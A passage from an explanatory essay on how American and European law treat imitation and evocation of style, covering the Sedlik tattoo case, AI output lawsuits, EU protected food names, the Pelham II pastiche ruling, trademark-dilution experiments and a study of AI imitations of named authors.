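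Buccafusco bases his own solution on the philosopher Nelson Goodman's view that an artist's style includes what they choose to paint as well as how they paint it. He concludes that a copyright protects a particular manner applied to a particular subject, and that a defendant infringes only by taking both. He imagines a painter, Leo, who learns to paint like an older artist, Frida, and uses her technique for a view of his home town in Oregon, which she never painted. On this view, Leo is free to do this, whether he paints the picture himself or gets it by prompting a model trained on her work.

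Under this rule Columbia would probably still lose to Steinberg, because its poster took his subject along with his line. But the rule does not solve Hand's problem, because somebody still has to choose the level of description. Leo's picture and one of Frida's have the same subject if it is described as "a field at sunset", but not if it is described as "a field outside this town".

### A photograph and a tattoo

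The strongest recent attack on "total concept and feel" came from a case in which there was little doubt about the copying. In 1989 Jeffrey Sedlik photographed the jazz trumpeter Miles Davis with his fingers raised to his lips, as if to hush the viewer. Sedlik arranged the fingers to suggest a series of musical notes, adjusted Davis's hair, chose his clothes and lit him against black. In 2017 the tattoo artist Katherine Von Drachenberg, known on television as Kat Von D, used the photograph to tattoo Davis on a friend's arm as a gift. She traced it on a light box to make a stencil, then did nearly all the shading by hand with a print of the photograph beside her. Her shop posted on social media that the result was "100% exactly the same as the reference".

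In January 2024 a Los Angeles jury decided that the tattoo on the friend's arm wasn't substantially similar to the photograph. Von Drachenberg had pointed out that the tattoo changed the hair and shading and left out the black background. The jury reached the same verdict on a sketch and four social media posts. Von Drachenberg conceded similarity for four other images, which showed the photograph itself, and the jury found those to be fair use.

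On 2 January 2026, a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel upheld the verdict. Under the court's precedents, judges don't second-guess a jury on the intrinsic test, and a claimant who fails that test loses however strong the extrinsic evidence is. But two of the three judges wrote separately to say the precedents were wrong and that, without the intrinsic test, they would have found infringement.

Judge Kim Wardlaw proposed abolishing the intrinsic test. She pointed out that jurors have to compare the "total concept" of two works even though the statute excludes concepts from protection, and that a work's feel may come from elements nobody owns. She read *Feist* as requiring judges to identify the original parts of a work and ask whether the defendant took them. She added that an ordinary observer may overlook real copying when the two works are in different media, and might rarely find that a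 tattoo and a photograph feel the same.

Judge Johnstone wrote that a jury's "job is to find facts, not feelings" and complained that the test favours defendants. A defendant can win before trial on the extrinsic test, but a claimant has to pass both the extrinsic and intrinsic tests and so almost always needs a jury. A defendant who loses can appeal on the ground that the similarities lay in unprotected elements, but a claimant who loses on the intrinsic test has no such ground, and the court has never reversed a jury's finding of no infringement under that test.

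Johnstone accepted that the test sometimes helps claimants too, when jurors respond to a mood or genre that copyright doesn't protect. Anyone accused of imitating a style faces that risk. One case can't show how often this happens, and *Sedlik* involves closer copying than imitation of a style, since Von Drachenberg's tattoo of Miles Davis reproduced the pose, light and framing of a single photograph. But if a jury can find no similarity between a photograph and a tattoo traced from it, a jury's opinion about two works that share only an atmosphere isn't good evidence that anyone took protected expression.

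The court is now reconsidering the test. On 17 February, Sedlik's lawyers asked for a rehearing, according to Glaser Weil's *Ninth Circuit Accepts En Banc Review in Sedlik Copyright Case*. On 9 June, a majority of the Ninth Circuit's active judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel and threw out the January opinion, so it is no longer precedent. At the 29 September hearing, Sedlik's counsel urged the judges to end the intrinsic test, according to Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case*. The Ninth Circuit's *Status of Pending En Banc Cases* (2026), dated 1 November, listed no decision.

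Replacing the test will be hard. Goldman, who teaches copyright, told Bloomberg Government that he doesn't know how to teach any of the similarity tests and that "it's just all vibes" (*Tattoo Copyright Case Sparks Calls to Replace 'Similarity' Test*). Wardlaw's alternative, which relies on filtration alone, would help photographers like Sedlik, who can list what they arranged, but it would probably hurt an illustrator whose best argument is that a new picture feels like one of hers.

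On the same day as the *Sedlik* opinion, another panel applied strict filtration in *Yonay v. Paramount* and ruled for Paramount without a trial. The heirs of Ehud Yonay had sued over the 2022 film *Top Gun: Maverick*. Yonay's 1983 magazine article "Top Guns", about the US Navy's school for fighter pilots, had led to the original *Top Gun*. IP Update's *Top Gun and all that jazz* concludes that general themes, shared facts and abstract similarities aren't enough, and that a claim based on selection and arrangement needs an original combination that also appears in the defendant's work. The film plainly recalled the article's world, but anyone could use the facts about the school. In June, Law360's *IP Notebook* listed the case among those likely to go to the Supreme Court.

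### Comparing AI outputs with their sources

A model can imitate an artist far more closely than the cola film does. In October 2022 an engineering student in Canada fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on thirty-two pictures by Hollie Mengert, who illustrates for the animation industry, and posted the result for anyone to download. Sobel prints four of her pictures beside four of the model's. The compositions clearly differ, but the overall look is strikingly similar.

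The student would win under Buccafusco's rule because the new pictures have different subjects. Under Sobel's reading, a court would have to examine whether the model had carried over a specific enough combination of Mengert's choices. Neither approach would help Mengert much if each new picture resembled all thirty-two of hers a little and none of them closely. Sobel attributes the difficulty to generative models being built to find and reproduce the kinds of similarity that lawyers are worst at describing. Lemley (2024) predicts in *How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down* that generative AI will put great strain on the idea–expression line and the substantial similarity test.

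Judge Vince Chhabria stated the traditional rule in *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), a suit by novelists and other writers over the training of Meta's language model, Llama. When the writers said that Llama would mimic their styles on request, he answered that "style is not copyrightable—only expression is". He was ruling on whether the training was fair use, not on whether a Llama story copied anyone's novel. He also said he would look less favourably on a model designed to produce works substantially similar to its training data.

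In October 2025, Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss a claim about ChatGPT's outputs in the lawsuit that the Authors Guild and a group of novelists brought against OpenAI. He compared George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* with outputs that included a detailed summary of the book and an outline for an alternative sequel in the same series. He thought a reasonable jury could find the summary and outline substantially similar to Martin's novels because they followed his plot, characters and themes. The ruling only lets the claim continue, and he left fair use for later.

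His reasoning has support in older New York cases. In 1993 the Second Circuit found that a book about the television series *Twin Peaks* infringed because it retold the episodes' plot twists in the same order as the scripts. But a short summary is very different from such a book. If the theory applied to every detailed summary, it would threaten many encyclopaedia articles, which would have to rely mostly on fair use for protection.

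The summary conveys most of Martin's story but almost nothing of his prose style. The result is close to the opposite of *Kadrey*. Copyright gives the least protection to what readers are most likely to call an author's voice. A flat retelling of Martin's plot may therefore infringe, while a new story about a lighthouse keeper probably doesn't, even if its style makes every fan think of him.

The line between plot and manner is less helpful for pictures. Alcon Entertainment, which produced the film *Blade Runner 2049*, sued Tesla in October 2024. Alcon says it refused to let Tesla use a still from the film at its robotaxi launch, and that Tesla used an AI generator to make a substitute within hours. The image shows a man in a long coat, seen from behind, looking out over a ruined city in an orange haze. Elon Musk mentioned *Blade Runner* while it was on the screen.

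Musk's remark and the refused request are good evidence that Tesla meant to recall the film, and may help show that it copied. They don't make the picture any more similar to the film. A lone figure, a long coat, ruins and coloured haze are all common in science fiction, and if a judge filtered out each one separately, Alcon would have very little left. Its better argument is the one that worked for Steinberg, that the picture combines these elements in the same way, with the same viewpoint, light and placement of the figure. A generator given the still would be more likely to carry over that combination than one asked only for a bleak future city.

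Studios have a stronger position when the output contains one of their characters. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025 over pictures of Yoda, Shrek, the Minions and others, and their complaint set the generated images beside the studios' own. Warner Bros. Discovery sued in September. It says that a prompt for a classic comic-book superhero battle produced images of its heroes, including Superman and Batman, although the prompt named no characters. Midjourney relies on fair use. It would have trouble arguing that the pictures share only a style with the films.

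The difference comes from the Ninth Circuit's test for characters, set out in the Batmobile case. A character must have physical as well as conceptual qualities, traits consistent enough for people to recognise it wherever it appears, and something especially distinctive that makes it more than a stock figure. Yoda easily meets this test, so his copyright owner can object to a picture of him even if the scene and drawing style appear in none of the films.

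This favours the cartoonist over the painters among the artists suing Midjourney in a separate case. Sarah Andersen's young woman with big eyes and a striped shirt might qualify for protection as a character if she is distinctive enough, and Andersen could then object to new comics about her in any style. Grzegorz Rutkowski's fantasy scenes share no such figure. To win a claim over an output, he would have to identify which of his paintings it resembles.

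## How does European law use the word evocation?

European courts use evocation as a legal test in two fields, with opposite results. A cheesemaker breaks the law if its label evokes a protected cheese, whereas a musician who has copied part of someone else's song may escape liability only if the new song evokes the old one.

### Protected food names

The EU keeps a register of food and drink names tied to particular places, such as Gorgonzola, Champagne and *queso manchego*. To use one of these designations of origin, producers must make the product in the area it refers to and follow a specification. The regulation forbids "any misuse, imitation or evocation" of a registered name, even if the label gives the product's true origin or adds a word such as "style" or "type". It doesn't define evocation, so the Court of Justice (CJEU) has had to interpret the term.

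The Court first interpreted evocation in 1999, after the Italian makers of Gorgonzola tried to stop sales of a soft blue cheese called Cambozola in Austria. It held that a product's name can evoke a registered name by including part of it, so that shoppers who read the product's name picture the protected one. The name Cambozola ends in the same two syllables as Gorgonzola, and the cheeses look much alike. The Court added that evocation is possible even when nobody is likely to confuse the two products.

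In 2018 the Court ruled on Glen Buchenbach, a whisky from a German distillery. The name contains no part of "Scotch Whisky", but many Scottish distilleries have names beginning with "Glen", a Scots word for a valley. The Court held that evocation doesn't require shared syllables. National judges must decide whether the name makes a consumer think directly of the protected product, and a vague association with Scotland isn't enough.

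In *Fundación Queso Manchego v IQC* (2019), the CJEU applied the test to pictures. IQC, a company in the Spanish region of La Mancha, sold some cheeses that had no right to the Manchego name. It called them "Rocinante", after Don Quixote's horse, and "Adarga de Oro", after an old word for the knight's leather shield. Its labels and website showed a figure resembling Don Quixote, a bony horse, sheep and windmills. The foundation that looks after the Manchego name sued, but two Spanish courts rejected its claim because they thought the images made people think of the region but not necessarily of the cheese.

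The CJEU held that a picture can evoke a registered name through "conceptual proximity", meaning closeness in meaning instead of in sound or appearance. In this case, a shopper would connect Don Quixote with La Mancha, and La Mancha with Manchego cheese. The Court required the image of the protected cheese to come to mind directly and left Spain's Supreme Court to decide whether it did, which that court later found. The lower courts had distinguished between evoking La Mancha and evoking its cheese. That distinction would make sense for a travel poster, but on a cheese label La Mancha can hardly suggest anything except its famous cheese, much as the game board in Samsung's advertisement could bring only one hostess to mind.

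The Court gave IQC no exemption for being in La Mancha. It reasoned that a local producer outside the scheme could otherwise profit unfairly from the cheese's reputation. This rule is strict for a company that wants to show its local landscape on its product.

The widest reading came in 2021, in a case about tapas bars called "Champanillo", roughly "little champagne", whose logo showed two glasses toasting. According to Cuatrecasas' *Protecting designations of origin and the concept of evocation* (2021), the first court dismissed the champagne producers' claim because the bars did not sell champagne. The CJEU held that the protection covers services as well as goods, and that the two sides' products need not be similar. National judges should ask whether consumers make a sufficiently clear and direct link between the bars' name and champagne. The producers don't have to prove that the bar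 owner intended the link, competed with them or confused anyone.

### Whose mind, and why confusion is irrelevant

Judges presume the reaction of an imaginary average European consumer who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, so a survey isn't essential. In the Manchego case the Court also allowed judges to consider only consumers in the country where people make or mainly eat the product. If Spaniards think of Manchego when they see the windmills on a label, the name is protected against that label across the EU, so the label could be unlawful in Finland even if few Finns would see the connection.

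The regulation's wording makes confusion irrelevant. Shoppers who see a clear "made in Germany" on the label know that the cheese isn't Gorgonzola, but the name Cambozola still makes them think of it. The CJEU also told the Spanish judges to consider whether they should assess all the potentially evocative words and pictures together. So several weak hints can add up to an evocation, even when the label honestly states the product's origin. In an American trade dress case, by contrast, a clear label can defeat the claim.

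The Court's better justification for the protection, given against IQC and the tapas bars, is that nobody should profit from a reputation that other producers built by following the rules. It also cited consumers' need for clear information about origin, but that reason is weak when the label is truthful and nobody is confused. The concern about free-riding also underlies the protection of EU marks with a reputation, but a brand owner must show unfair advantage or harm as well as a link, while for food names the link is enough.

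Coca-Cola couldn't use this law against the cola film, because the name "Coca-Cola" doesn't designate a place. But a small dairy could easily break it with an AI-generated label. If the dairy asks an image generator for a rustic label for a Spanish sheep's cheese, the result may show windmills and a thin man on a thin horse. Such a label can be unlawful even if nobody intended to refer to Manchego.

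### When someone has taken creative elements

In copyright, evocation matters later, once someone has taken protected expression and needs a defence. On 4 December 2025, the CJEU explained how to tell whether someone has taken protected expression, in a ruling on two furniture disputes, *Mio* and *Konektra*. In *Mio*, the Swedish manufacturer Asplund accused the furniture company Mio of copying its "Palais Royal" range of dining tables.

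National judges must ask whether the later product recognisably reproduces creative elements of the earlier one. The Court rejected a comparison of overall impressions, which the Dutch law firm De Brauw (2025) notes is the test for registered designs. Taking only part of a work can infringe if that part expresses the author's own creation. According to *CJEU judgment in Mio & Konektra about copyright protection*, two designers don't infringe each other's copyright merely by following the same trend, and independent creation is a full defence. The Court did not say how many creative choices a copier has to take, according to the same commentary.

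The European rule is nearly the opposite of the American intrinsic test, in which jurors compare the "total concept and feel" of two works. Jeffrey Sedlik would probably have done better under the European rule, because the tattoo kept the pose and light he had chosen for Miles Davis, however jurors felt about the two works as wholes. An illustrator whose imitator shares only a mood with her would do worse, because she would have to name the elements, as the Regional Court of Düsseldorf did for an electric guitar. Mondaq's *The Fender Stratocaster before the Regional Court of Düsseldorf* calls that judgment the first German application of the ruling.

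The Munich Regional Court I (2026) applied the recognisability test to AI music on 31 July, when it ruled against Suno, an American company whose system generates songs. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers, had tested the system with six well-known songs, including "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool". Its staff and lawyers entered each song's original lyrics, its title and a general style such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices", but did not specify a melody or harmony. They repeated the same prompt between 4 and 176 times for each song, and GEMA sued over the outputs that it thought showed the copying most clearly.

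The judges found that an average listener would recognise protected elements of the songs in the disputed Suno outputs. They held Suno responsible, rather than the person typing the prompts, because the model and its training determined the music. The ruling is not final, according to Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026). Repeated prompting produced recognisable copies in some attempts, but this doesn't show how often an ordinary user would get one.

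The judges also had to consider American law, because Suno trained its models in the United States. They called the American test of substantial similarity "identical" to the European requirement, which is an overstatement. Both tests disregard elements that nobody owns, but in the Ninth Circuit a claimant who passes that stage can still lose on overall feel, which the CJEU has declared irrelevant.

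### Pelham II and the pastiche exception

Someone who has recognisably taken creative elements may still rely on a copyright exception. EU law lets member states permit uses "for the purpose of caricature, parody or pastiche", and since 2019 it has required them to do so for material that people upload to content-sharing platforms. The meaning of pastiche was unclear until the CJEU's Grand Chamber ruled on it in *Pelham II* on 14 April 2026.

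The dispute concerns "Nur mir", a 1997 hip-hop song in which the producer Moses Pelham looped about two seconds of rhythm from "Metall auf Metall", a 1977 track by the German electronic band Kraftwerk. In 2019 the CJEU held that even a very short sample needs the record producer's permission unless it is no longer recognisable to the ear. Germany introduced a pastiche exception on 7 June 2021, and a Hamburg appeal court held that it covered the song from that date.

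García Vidal (2026) explains in *Use as pastiche of another person's work or rendition protected by copyright* that the CJEU defined pastiche largely by ruling things out. Everyday usage didn't help, because people seldom use the word and may mean either a deceptive imitation or an open tribute. The judges learned more from the legislation, which lists pastiche beside caricature and parody. If a pastiche had to be funny, the word would add nothing to parody. If it covered everything that evokes a work and differs from it, the other two terms would be redundant. Artists' freedom of expression counted against a narrow reading, and copyright owners' rights against protecting concealed imitation or plagiarism.

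The CJEU (2026) therefore set these conditions for a pastiche:

1. It evokes one or more existing works.
2. It is noticeably different from them.
3. It openly uses some of their characteristic elements, which may be ones that copyright protects.
4. It uses them to engage with the works in an artistic or creative dialogue that is recognisable as such.

The dialogue can be an open imitation of style, a tribute, or humorous or critical engagement, and the Court allowed for other forms. The third condition has to include protected elements because using unprotected ones doesn't require an exception.

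A pastiche need only be recognisable to someone who knows the earlier work and has the understanding needed to follow the reference, whatever the creator intended. It doesn't matter whether a listener who has never heard Kraftwerk would recognise it. The food cases depend on an ordinary shopper, so a reference that only enthusiasts would notice is not unlawful evocation on a cheese label, but it is recognisable enough for a pastiche. The copyright scholar Eleonora Rosati suggests in IPKat's *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche* that the same knowledgeable person might also decide whether elements are recognisable under *Mio* and *Konektra*. The Munich judges applied the standard of an average music listener.

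The Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, had proposed a narrower definition centred on imitating a work's "aesthetic language". That difference probably matters to Pelham, because the Hamburg court had found "Nur mir" to be neither a stylistic imitation nor a joke, according to IPPT's *CJEU* (2026). It had also found that the song engages artistically with the rhythm by moving it into another genre while leaving it recognisable. That sounds like a dialogue, but the CJEU only interprets EU law and leaves the decision to the German Federal Court of Justice, according to its press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for 'pastiche'* (2026).

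The first three conditions are fairly easy to apply, but the fourth isn't. Recognising the source can't separate pastiche from plagiarism, because a knowledgeable listener will spot the borrowing in both. The listener must also recognise that the new work is doing something with the source. AIPPI's *Pelham II* criticises the judgment for not specifying how much a work must transform its material for this to be recognisable. Wolters Kluwer's *All you need is dialogue* (2026) adds that if humorous engagement is a form of dialogue, every parody seems to be a pastiche too, which is the redundancy the Court wanted to avoid.

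### Can an AI output be in dialogue with a work?

Andrés Guadamuz, who writes about technology law, makes the best-known case that AI output can qualify for the pastiche exception in TechnoLlama's *Pastiche?*. Before *Pelham II*, an AI model's lack of intent to pay tribute looked like a good reason to deny it the exception. Now only the result matters, so the model's intent is irrelevant if someone familiar with the source can see the picture's dialogue with it. The person who wrote the prompt usually meant to refer to the artist anyway.

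His examples are a llama in the style of Gustav Klimt and Superman as Caspar David Friedrich might have painted him. The llama is a poor example because Klimt died in 1918 and his copyrights have expired, so nobody needs an exception to imitate him. Superman is a better example because the picture would use a protected character's red cape and S-shield, and the joke or tribute would lie in placing him in a Romantic landscape.

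Guadamuz accepts that a model has only copied a training picture if it reproduces it closely enough for people to mistake one for the other. He also accepts that a generic fantasy landscape, which averages thousands of pictures, isn't in dialogue with any of them. Migliore (2026), in *From Sampling to Generative AI*, agrees that memorised copies fall outside the exception. She thinks the pictures that ChatGPT users made in 2025 in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio, may satisfy all four conditions if they contain protected elements of the studio's films.

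Migliore also thinks it is difficult to decide whose recognition counts, and when. Users don't control the training data, so a prompt can produce a reference to a work the user has never seen. The CJEU's test seems to cover this case, since it doesn't depend on the user's knowledge. But it has the odd result that a person can enter a dialogue with a film without knowing the film exists.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya is more sceptical in *The pastiche exception in copyright law* (2026). It expects judges to look at what the human contributed, such as revisions and editorial choices. A user who asks for something "in the style of" an artist and publishes the first plausible result may struggle to show a recognisable creative conversation. This is hard to reconcile with an objective test, because two users might produce the same picture, one at the first attempt and the other after fifty revisions,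 and a knowledgeable viewer would see the same amount of dialogue in both.

The firm's point about substitution is stronger. The firm cites an English case about a dining show based on the television comedy *Only Fools and Horses*. The organisers moved the characters to a restaurant but kept their backstories and catchphrases, and wanted diners to feel they were meeting the originals. The judge held that this was reproduction. Many AI pictures of film characters do much the same, and on that reasoning an ordinary new scene with Yoda wouldn't be a pastiche. Superman in Friedrich's landscape might be, because the clash between the two sources gives a viewer something to recognise besides Superman.

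Westkamp (2025), in *Borrowed Plumes*, written before the ruling, argues that pastiche is broad because it protects people's freedom to communicate, especially on online platforms, and that lawyers should strictly separate that freedom from the use of AI. He worries that AI companies will argue for treating their systems as legal persons with artistic freedom. He would instead give artists a personality right to forbid AI uses or demand payment for them. The CJEU's reasoning partly supports him, since the court justified the exception by users' fundamental rights, which a model does not have. But Westkamp limits his argument to fully automated creations. When a person chooses a prompt and publishes the picture, that person's freedom is at stake.

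The importance of this debate is disputed, because imitating an artist's style may not need an exception at all. IPKat's *ECS's Opinion on Pelham II and its potential implications for AI-generated pastiches* (2025) argues that some styles must be protected expression, since artists sue over them and AI companies raise defences such as pastiche. That is weak evidence, because lawyers routinely plead defences they may not need. The Advocate General argued more convincingly that someone who closely imitates the style of a single work may take elements that are original, especially in combination, which is close to Sobel's position in the American debate. The CJEU didn't address this point, though it listed "overt stylistic imitation" as a form of dialogue.

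Even a work that qualifies as pastiche has to pass the three-step test, a general limit on copyright exceptions in the same EU legislation. The test confines exceptions to certain special cases, which must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. The CJEU didn't mention it in *Pelham II*. Guadamuz and Migliore expect it to matter most for AI, because a system that sells cheap pictures by the million may displace the artists it imitates in a way that one hip-hop song does not displace Kraftwerk. The test is awkward to apply to a single user's picture, which does little harm on its own, so a judge would have to decide whether to count the system's whole output.

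The cola film uses the illustrator's style in a street scene that she never drew. If the scene takes only her thick outlines and flat colours, the company probably needs no exception. If it also copies the leaning houses from her bakery drawing, the company would have to show a dialogue with that drawing. People who know her work would recognise the houses, but they would struggle to see any purpose for them beyond decorating a wall behind a bottle. The company also avoided paying her for a commission, which would count against it under the three-step test.

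## Does being evoked harm the source?

Even if a program could reliably detect that the cola film reminds most viewers of Coca-Cola, that would matter in an American dilution case only if the reminder was likely to damage Coca-Cola. Such damage isn't obvious, since companies spend a great deal of money reminding people of their brands. Researchers have looked for it in the laboratory. Artists and writers fear a different harm, losing customers to imitations, and a recent experiment with AI-written fiction offers some evidence about that.

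### What blurring is supposed to do

Suppose a bar in Brooklyn is called Apple, and nobody thinks the computer company owns it. On a common psychological account, memory is a network that links a brand name to its maker, its products and qualities such as "expensive". A regular at the bar also comes to link "Apple" to cocktails. The theory of blurring predicts that this person will then be slightly slower or less reliable at connecting "Apple" to computers.

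Someone can therefore connect the bar with the computer company without the company's name becoming any less tied to computers, and in that case nothing has been blurred. But *Testing for Trademark Dilution in Court and the Lab* (Beebe, Germano and colleagues, 2019) reports that most federal courts have accepted the association alone as proof of blurring. Nike, for example, sued Nikepal, which sold glass syringes and other laboratory products. In a telephone survey of Nikepal's current and prospective customers, 87% said the name made them think of Nike, and the judge took this as evidence of blurring. The survey didn't measure whether "Nike" had become less closely tied to sportswear, and the reminder might even have strengthened that tie.

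Courts have also accepted surveys of confusion as evidence of dilution. This makes even less sense, because a customer who believes that Apple, the computer company, has opened a bar still thinks "Apple" means one company.

### Timing the link

Maureen Morrin and Jacob Jacoby ran the pioneering laboratory test in 2000, with 64 people. Thirty-three of them saw six text-only advertisements. Three were ordinary advertisements for well-known brands, and one was for Dogiva dog biscuits. The other two were for Heineken popcorn and Hyatt legal services. One of these two, which varied between participants, carried a note denying any connection with the famous company, and the other was presented as that company's new line. One control group saw unrelated advertisements in place of the three unusual ones, and the other saw advertisements for Heineken beer, Hyatt hotels and Godiva chocolate.

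Participants then saw two items on a computer, one after the other, such as "Godiva" and "chocolates", and pressed a key as quickly and accurately as they could to say whether the items matched. For Heineken and Godiva, those who had seen the diluting advertisements took 836 milliseconds on average, compared with 713 for those who had seen unrelated advertisements and 672 for those who had seen advertisements for the real products. Across all three brands, the diluted group judged 73.1% of the matches correctly, compared with 84.3% and 88.9% in the control groups.

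The Hyatt result was the opposite. The diluted group responded in 680 milliseconds, the same as people who had seen hotel advertisements and 130 milliseconds faster than people who had seen unrelated ones. The groups were small, and the Heineken and Godiva average combines examples of blurring with the dog biscuits, which Morrin and Jacoby meant as an example of tarnishment. Beebe and colleagues also found the published accuracy figures inconsistent with one another and hard to accept.

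After a follow-up study of whether people could recall what a brand sells, Morrin and Jacoby concluded that very strong brands appear immune to dilution. If so, the federal statute may protect brands that don't need it, because it covers only household names.

In 2006 Chris Pullig, Carolyn Simmons and Richard Netemeyer tested 89 people with Big Red, a cinnamon chewing gum. An advertisement for Big Red snack bars slowed people's responses to the gum by 119 to 334 milliseconds, compared with the same advertisement under a made-up name. An advertisement for Big Red bubble gum sped them up by 174 to 327 milliseconds. A similar product under the same name seemed to reinforce the brand. If this carries over to packaging, another cola in a ribbed bottle may remind people what Coca-Cola sells.

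### Dilution or surprise?

Beebe and colleagues first ran a trial of the same kind of experiment on a hundred people. Some saw an advertisement for Mercedes or Infiniti toothpaste along with three ordinary advertisements, and the control group saw only the ordinary ones. People who had seen the Mercedes toothpaste were about 0.19 seconds slower to match Mercedes with cars, much as earlier studies would predict. But they were also 0.38 seconds slower to match McDonald's with hamburgers, one of sixteen pairs unrelated to Mercedes on which they were slower. The toothpaste advertisement can't have blurred McDonald's, and the researchers suspected that its oddness had made people wary or distracted them.

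They repeated the trial with one change, giving the control group an equally odd advertisement, for Nike toothpaste. The number of statistically significant delays fell from twenty-nine to four, and none of the four involved Mercedes or Infiniti.

The full version had 1,343 participants and both kinds of control group. The Mercedes toothpaste group took 0.075 seconds longer to match Mercedes with luxury than people who had seen only ordinary advertisements, a difference the researchers counted as significant. The delay disappeared when the group was compared with people who had seen Nike toothpaste. Only one of the thirty pairs, McDonald's and hamburgers, still showed a significant delay. Chance alone would be expected to produce one or two such delays in thirty comparisons.

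One result doesn't fit so neatly. Of the people who had seen Mercedes toothpaste, 97.2% agreed that Mercedes matched cars, compared with 99.5% of those who had seen Nike toothpaste. The difference was small but statistically significant. It might reflect blurring, or a few people may have thought the researchers were asking about the pairing in the advertisement.

Some scholars who read a draft suggested that surprise might be the harm, because odd pairings could make shoppers slower with every brand. The researchers replied that people in a laboratory don't know which prompts matter and so attend to all of them, whereas shoppers ignore most of what they see. That seems right, and even if it isn't, a harm to all brands would be a poor reason to let one of them sue.

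### Association without damage

Reaction times are an indirect measure, so Beebe and colleagues also asked 2,012 people how strongly they associated each car brand with various words, on a five-point scale from "a great deal" to "not at all".

| Brand | Advertisement seen | Associate it with toothpaste at all | Associate it with cars "a great deal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes | Ordinary ones only | 4% | 84% |
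| Mercedes | Also Mercedes toothpaste | 27% | 81% |
| Infiniti | Ordinary ones only | 6% | 59% |
| Infiniti | Also Infiniti toothpaste | 45% | 52% |

A single advertisement created the new association in many people. On average, it didn't weaken the old associations with cars, luxury or wealth, or make either brand seem cheap. The only sign of blurring was a statistically significant shift in answers about cars for Infiniti, the less familiar brand. Most of that shift was from "a great deal" to "a lot", and about 77% of each group chose one of those two answers. The control group in this study saw no odd advertisement, so surprise might also explain the shift.

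Another 1,009 people ranked five familiar car brands in order of preference. Those who had seen toothpaste under the Mercedes or Infiniti name did not rank that brand statistically significantly lower than those who had seen Nike toothpaste. The test was too imprecise to rule out a drop of about half a place out of five.

These experiments strongly suggest that a court, or a classifier, should not treat recognition as proof of blurring. The toothpaste advertisements used the famous name itself, which evokes a brand far more directly than a bottle shape does, and the damage was still negligible or absent. But the experiments don't rule out blurring. Participants saw one plain text advertisement, once, whereas the law is meant to prevent harm from many firms using a name for years. *Trademark dilution by blurring* (Macias and Cervino, 2022) lists other studies that report effects on a brand's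 image and on people's intention to buy it.

The evidence from real markets is also thin. In *The Myth of Buick Aspirin*, Heald and Brauneis (2011) examined how often firms share brand names, because Congress had assumed that uses like "Buick aspirin" were common. They found that sharing had declined significantly, probably in part because of dilution laws, so the laws may have prevented some of the cases that would show whether sharing does harm. They still thought the harm "unlikely ever to occur".

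Beebe and colleagues propose that a brand owner should have to show, by a survey like theirs, that the new mark noticeably weakens the old associations or makes people less willing to buy. They also suspect that judges who accept bare association are really objecting to free-riding. The idea of dilution came to America from a 1924 German ruling about the trademark Odol, which condemned the defendant for taking the fruit of another's labour. Frank Schechter left that finding out of his translation, and Congress has twice declined to add a rule against free-riding to the statute. If free-riding is the real complaint, recognition is much better evidence because it shows what the imitator gained, though it still doesn't show that the owner lost anything.

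### AI imitations of named authors

For an author whose style a model can imitate, a more concrete worry than blurring is that readers will choose the imitation instead. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested how good such imitations are. They hired 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of fifty celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. The writers and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same brief: twenty sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of the passage's content.

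The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) to imitate thirty living authors. They bought each author's complete works as e-books, cut them into short passages and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one. They then trained a separate copy of the model for each author to turn such descriptions back into the author's prose. The passages these models wrote shared little wording with the originals, so they evoked the authors without reproducing their text.

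The same 28 writers then judged pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which and never judging their own. A group of 516 college-educated readers recruited online also judged pairs. For each pair, the judges chose either the better-written passage or the one closer to the real author's style. When judging style, they also saw a passage by that author.

| Judges | Question | Chose AI, prompted models | Chose AI, fine-tuned models |
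|---|---|---|---|
| MFA writers | Closer to the author's style | 29% (0.16) | 74% (8.16) |
| MFA writers | Better written | 27% (0.13) | 58% (1.87) |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 51% (1.06) | 80% (16.65) |
| General readers | Better written | 57% (1.82) | 70% (5.42) |

The figures in brackets are the paper's odds ratios, which compare the odds of choosing the AI passage with the odds of choosing the human one. These ratios can make the preferences look stronger than they were. A ratio of 8.16 means that judges chose the AI passage about three times in four, not eight times in nine. The percentages for prompted models come from the same conversion.

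Fine-tuning clearly improved the imitations and removed the clichés that made the prompted models' writing recognizable as AI. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The AI was ahead on style for 29 of the 30 authors. However, each fine-tuned model contributed only one passage, and the general readers seldom agreed with one another.

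The human competitors were talented imitators, not the authors they imitated. Nobody chose between a new passage in Atwood's style and one by Atwood, so the experiment shows that a model can rival other people who write like her, but it doesn't measure how many of her readers would switch to the imitations. The judges also didn't know which passages were AI-written, and a reader who buys a book for its author may care whether AI wrote it.

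Fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost between $25 and $276, with a median of $81. The MFA writers would charge about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length, so the saving at the median is 99.7%. That figure leaves out the work a person would still have to do to steer, join together and edit the raw text into a coherent novel. Even if that work cost several thousand dollars, the imitation would be much cheaper.

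### Market dilution in copyright

A lost sale isn't automatically a legal harm, and human novelists often imitate each other. Training a model gives authors another argument, because the developer has to copy whole books to do it. The developer therefore needs a defence even if no output infringes, which in the United States is usually fair use. One of the four fair use factors is the effect of the copying on the market for the copied work.

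In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided in June 2025, Judge Chhabria held that this factor could cover what he called market dilution. The phrase has nothing to do with famous marks. It means that a model trained on books can fill the market with new books that compete with them. A reader who buys an AI-written romance instead of a human one has still replaced a human author's book, or as he put it, "indirect substitution is still substitution". According to Chakrabarty and colleagues, authors relying on his theory would have to answer four questions:

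1. Can the system produce such books now, or will it soon?
2. What are the markets for the authors' own books, and do AI books compete there?
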